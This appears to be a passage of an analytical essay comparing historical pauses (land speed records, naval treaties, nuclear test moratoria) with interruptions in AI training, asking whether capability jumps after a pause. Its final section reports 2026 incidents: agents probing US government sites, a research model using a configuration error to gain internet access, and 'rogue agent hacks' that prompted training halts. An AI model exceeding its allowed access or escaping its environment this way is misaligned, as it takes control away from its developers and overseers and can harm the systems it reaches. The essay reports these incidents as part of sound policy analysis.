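| Most battleship building, 1922 to 1936 | Shrank in some shipbuilding industries, while aircraft improved | The first new ships took more than three years |
| American and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961 | Grew: weapons design and production continued | An immediate Soviet surge and a slower American one |
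| Growth of the largest AI training runs, 2023 to 2025 | Grew fast | A run 17 times the size of GPT-4 |
| Some OpenAI training, 2026 | Probably grew | Training resumed, with no known jump in size |

The Second World War interrupted attempts on the land speed record, but engineers kept developing aircraft engines, including the first jet engines. Private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and by 1965 the record had risen from 394 to 601 miles per hour. That was still slightly below the old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

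This resembles case A because an input kept improving for other customers and then made a sudden jump possible. But racing teams bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so their inactivity couldn't slow engine development. AI developers are major buyers of chips, so a pause in training would reduce demand for chips. Record attempts were also a hobby that typically cost a few million dollars at most, so the years between engines becoming available and a new record are weak evidence of how long a rich AI company would wait.

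### Warships and nuclear tests

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the main naval powers from building battleships, with a few exceptions, and a second treaty extended the ban to the end of 1936. Britain's capacity to make armour and heavy guns shrank during the ban. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, but the first, King George V, didn't enter service until December 1940. The American battleship North Carolina took three and a half years from the start of construction to enter service.

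After the ban ended, Japan completed a much larger battleship, the Yamato, but it took just over four years to build. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, roughly twice as much as Japan's largest battleships from before the treaty. An AI developer might similarly have to wait years after a pause for a cluster large enough for its next training run.

Some people see overhang in the American naval build-up that followed. By one set of figures, the US Navy's total tonnage grew 5.8-fold between 1940 and 1945. Its carrier strength grew more than eightfold, by a rough count that gives small escort carriers less weight. The carriers benefited from aircraft that had kept improving while the treaties limited ships. Wartime yards also built carriers quickly, completing the Essex in 20 months.

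Heninger at first thought the naval tonnage figures showed overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him not to trust the figures. They mix warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. He found no dataset for the period that was accurate even to within a factor of two.

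The United States was at war and would have built many ships even if there had never been a treaty, so better data wouldn't show how much of the shipbuilding resulted from the treaty ending. The build times are more reliable than the totals, and they suggest a gradual increase. The wartime surge is better evidence of what a government can do with emergency spending, which could also follow the collapse of an AI agreement.

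Nuclear testing restarted much faster. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped their tests in late 1958 without a treaty, but the two larger powers kept designing and producing weapons. The American arsenal roughly tripled by 1961. In July 1961 Soviet leaders told their weapons scientists to prepare for new tests, and the first took place on 1 September. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests that year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. Nearly all of them took place within about two months, compared with 34 tests in the whole of 1958.

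The United States was less prepared. It carried out an underground test on 15 September but needed until 25 April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere. It still carried out 96 tests in 1962, up from 77 in 1958. Both countries had bombs and trained scientists, so the difference in timing came largely from preparation. A developer that links its sites and rehearses its next run during a pause could gain a similar head start over a rival with as many chips.

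The comparison has limits, because weapons scientists could prepare dozens of tests in parallel, and each explosion was over in an instant. A large training run occupies a whole cluster for months, and the developer can't make up for slow preparation by starting many smaller runs. The Soviet surge is therefore better evidence that training could restart immediately than that its scale could immediately jump a hundredfold.

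### Interruptions in AI training

The growth of the largest pretraining runs after GPT-4 looks a little like a pause followed by a leap. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For the next 23 months, the largest known models used at most 2.4 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Then, in February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which had used about 17 times as much as GPT-4. The trend of fivefold growth a year would have given a 22-fold increase by then, so the largest run had almost caught up with it.

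Developers spent the two-year gap after GPT-4 preparing for larger training runs, which nobody had banned. Chipmakers delivered over a million H100s in 2024, xAI built Colossus 1, and OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5. Heninger found a similar pattern in fibre-optic cables, whose performance stalled until engineers had solved three problems at once and then returned to its trend. He doesn't count this as overhang, because the delay came from the technology itself. The gap after GPT-4 likewise shows that growth can come in large steps, but it doesn't show what happens when developers have to stop preparing.

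OpenAI's training halts in 2026 were actual stops, but they were short and self-imposed. The first followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

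Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work during the pause. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, after the two weeks had ended. The pause therefore stopped some of the most advanced post-training but left OpenAI's engineers and most of its chips with other work to do.

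In late September OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

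The halt lasted about four weeks. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reports that the trigger was a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, which differs from Condon's account. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building offline environments for training and using the company's strongest models to look for ways out of them.

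Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had a similar interruption over the summer, when it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one involving Claude Mythos 5.

Both companies could keep adding chips during these halts, so their compute probably kept growing. But the halts were too short to show whether that growth leads to a jump in training scale once a halt ends. At fivefold growth a year, the trend rises by about 13% in four weeks, and even OpenAI's two halts together would have left it only about 20% behind the trend. Developers no longer publish the sizes of their runs, so outsiders couldn't detect a rebound that small. The halts show that a developer can restart within weeks when its staff, clusters and customers are still in place. Such a quick restart would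 be much less certain after a pause of several years.
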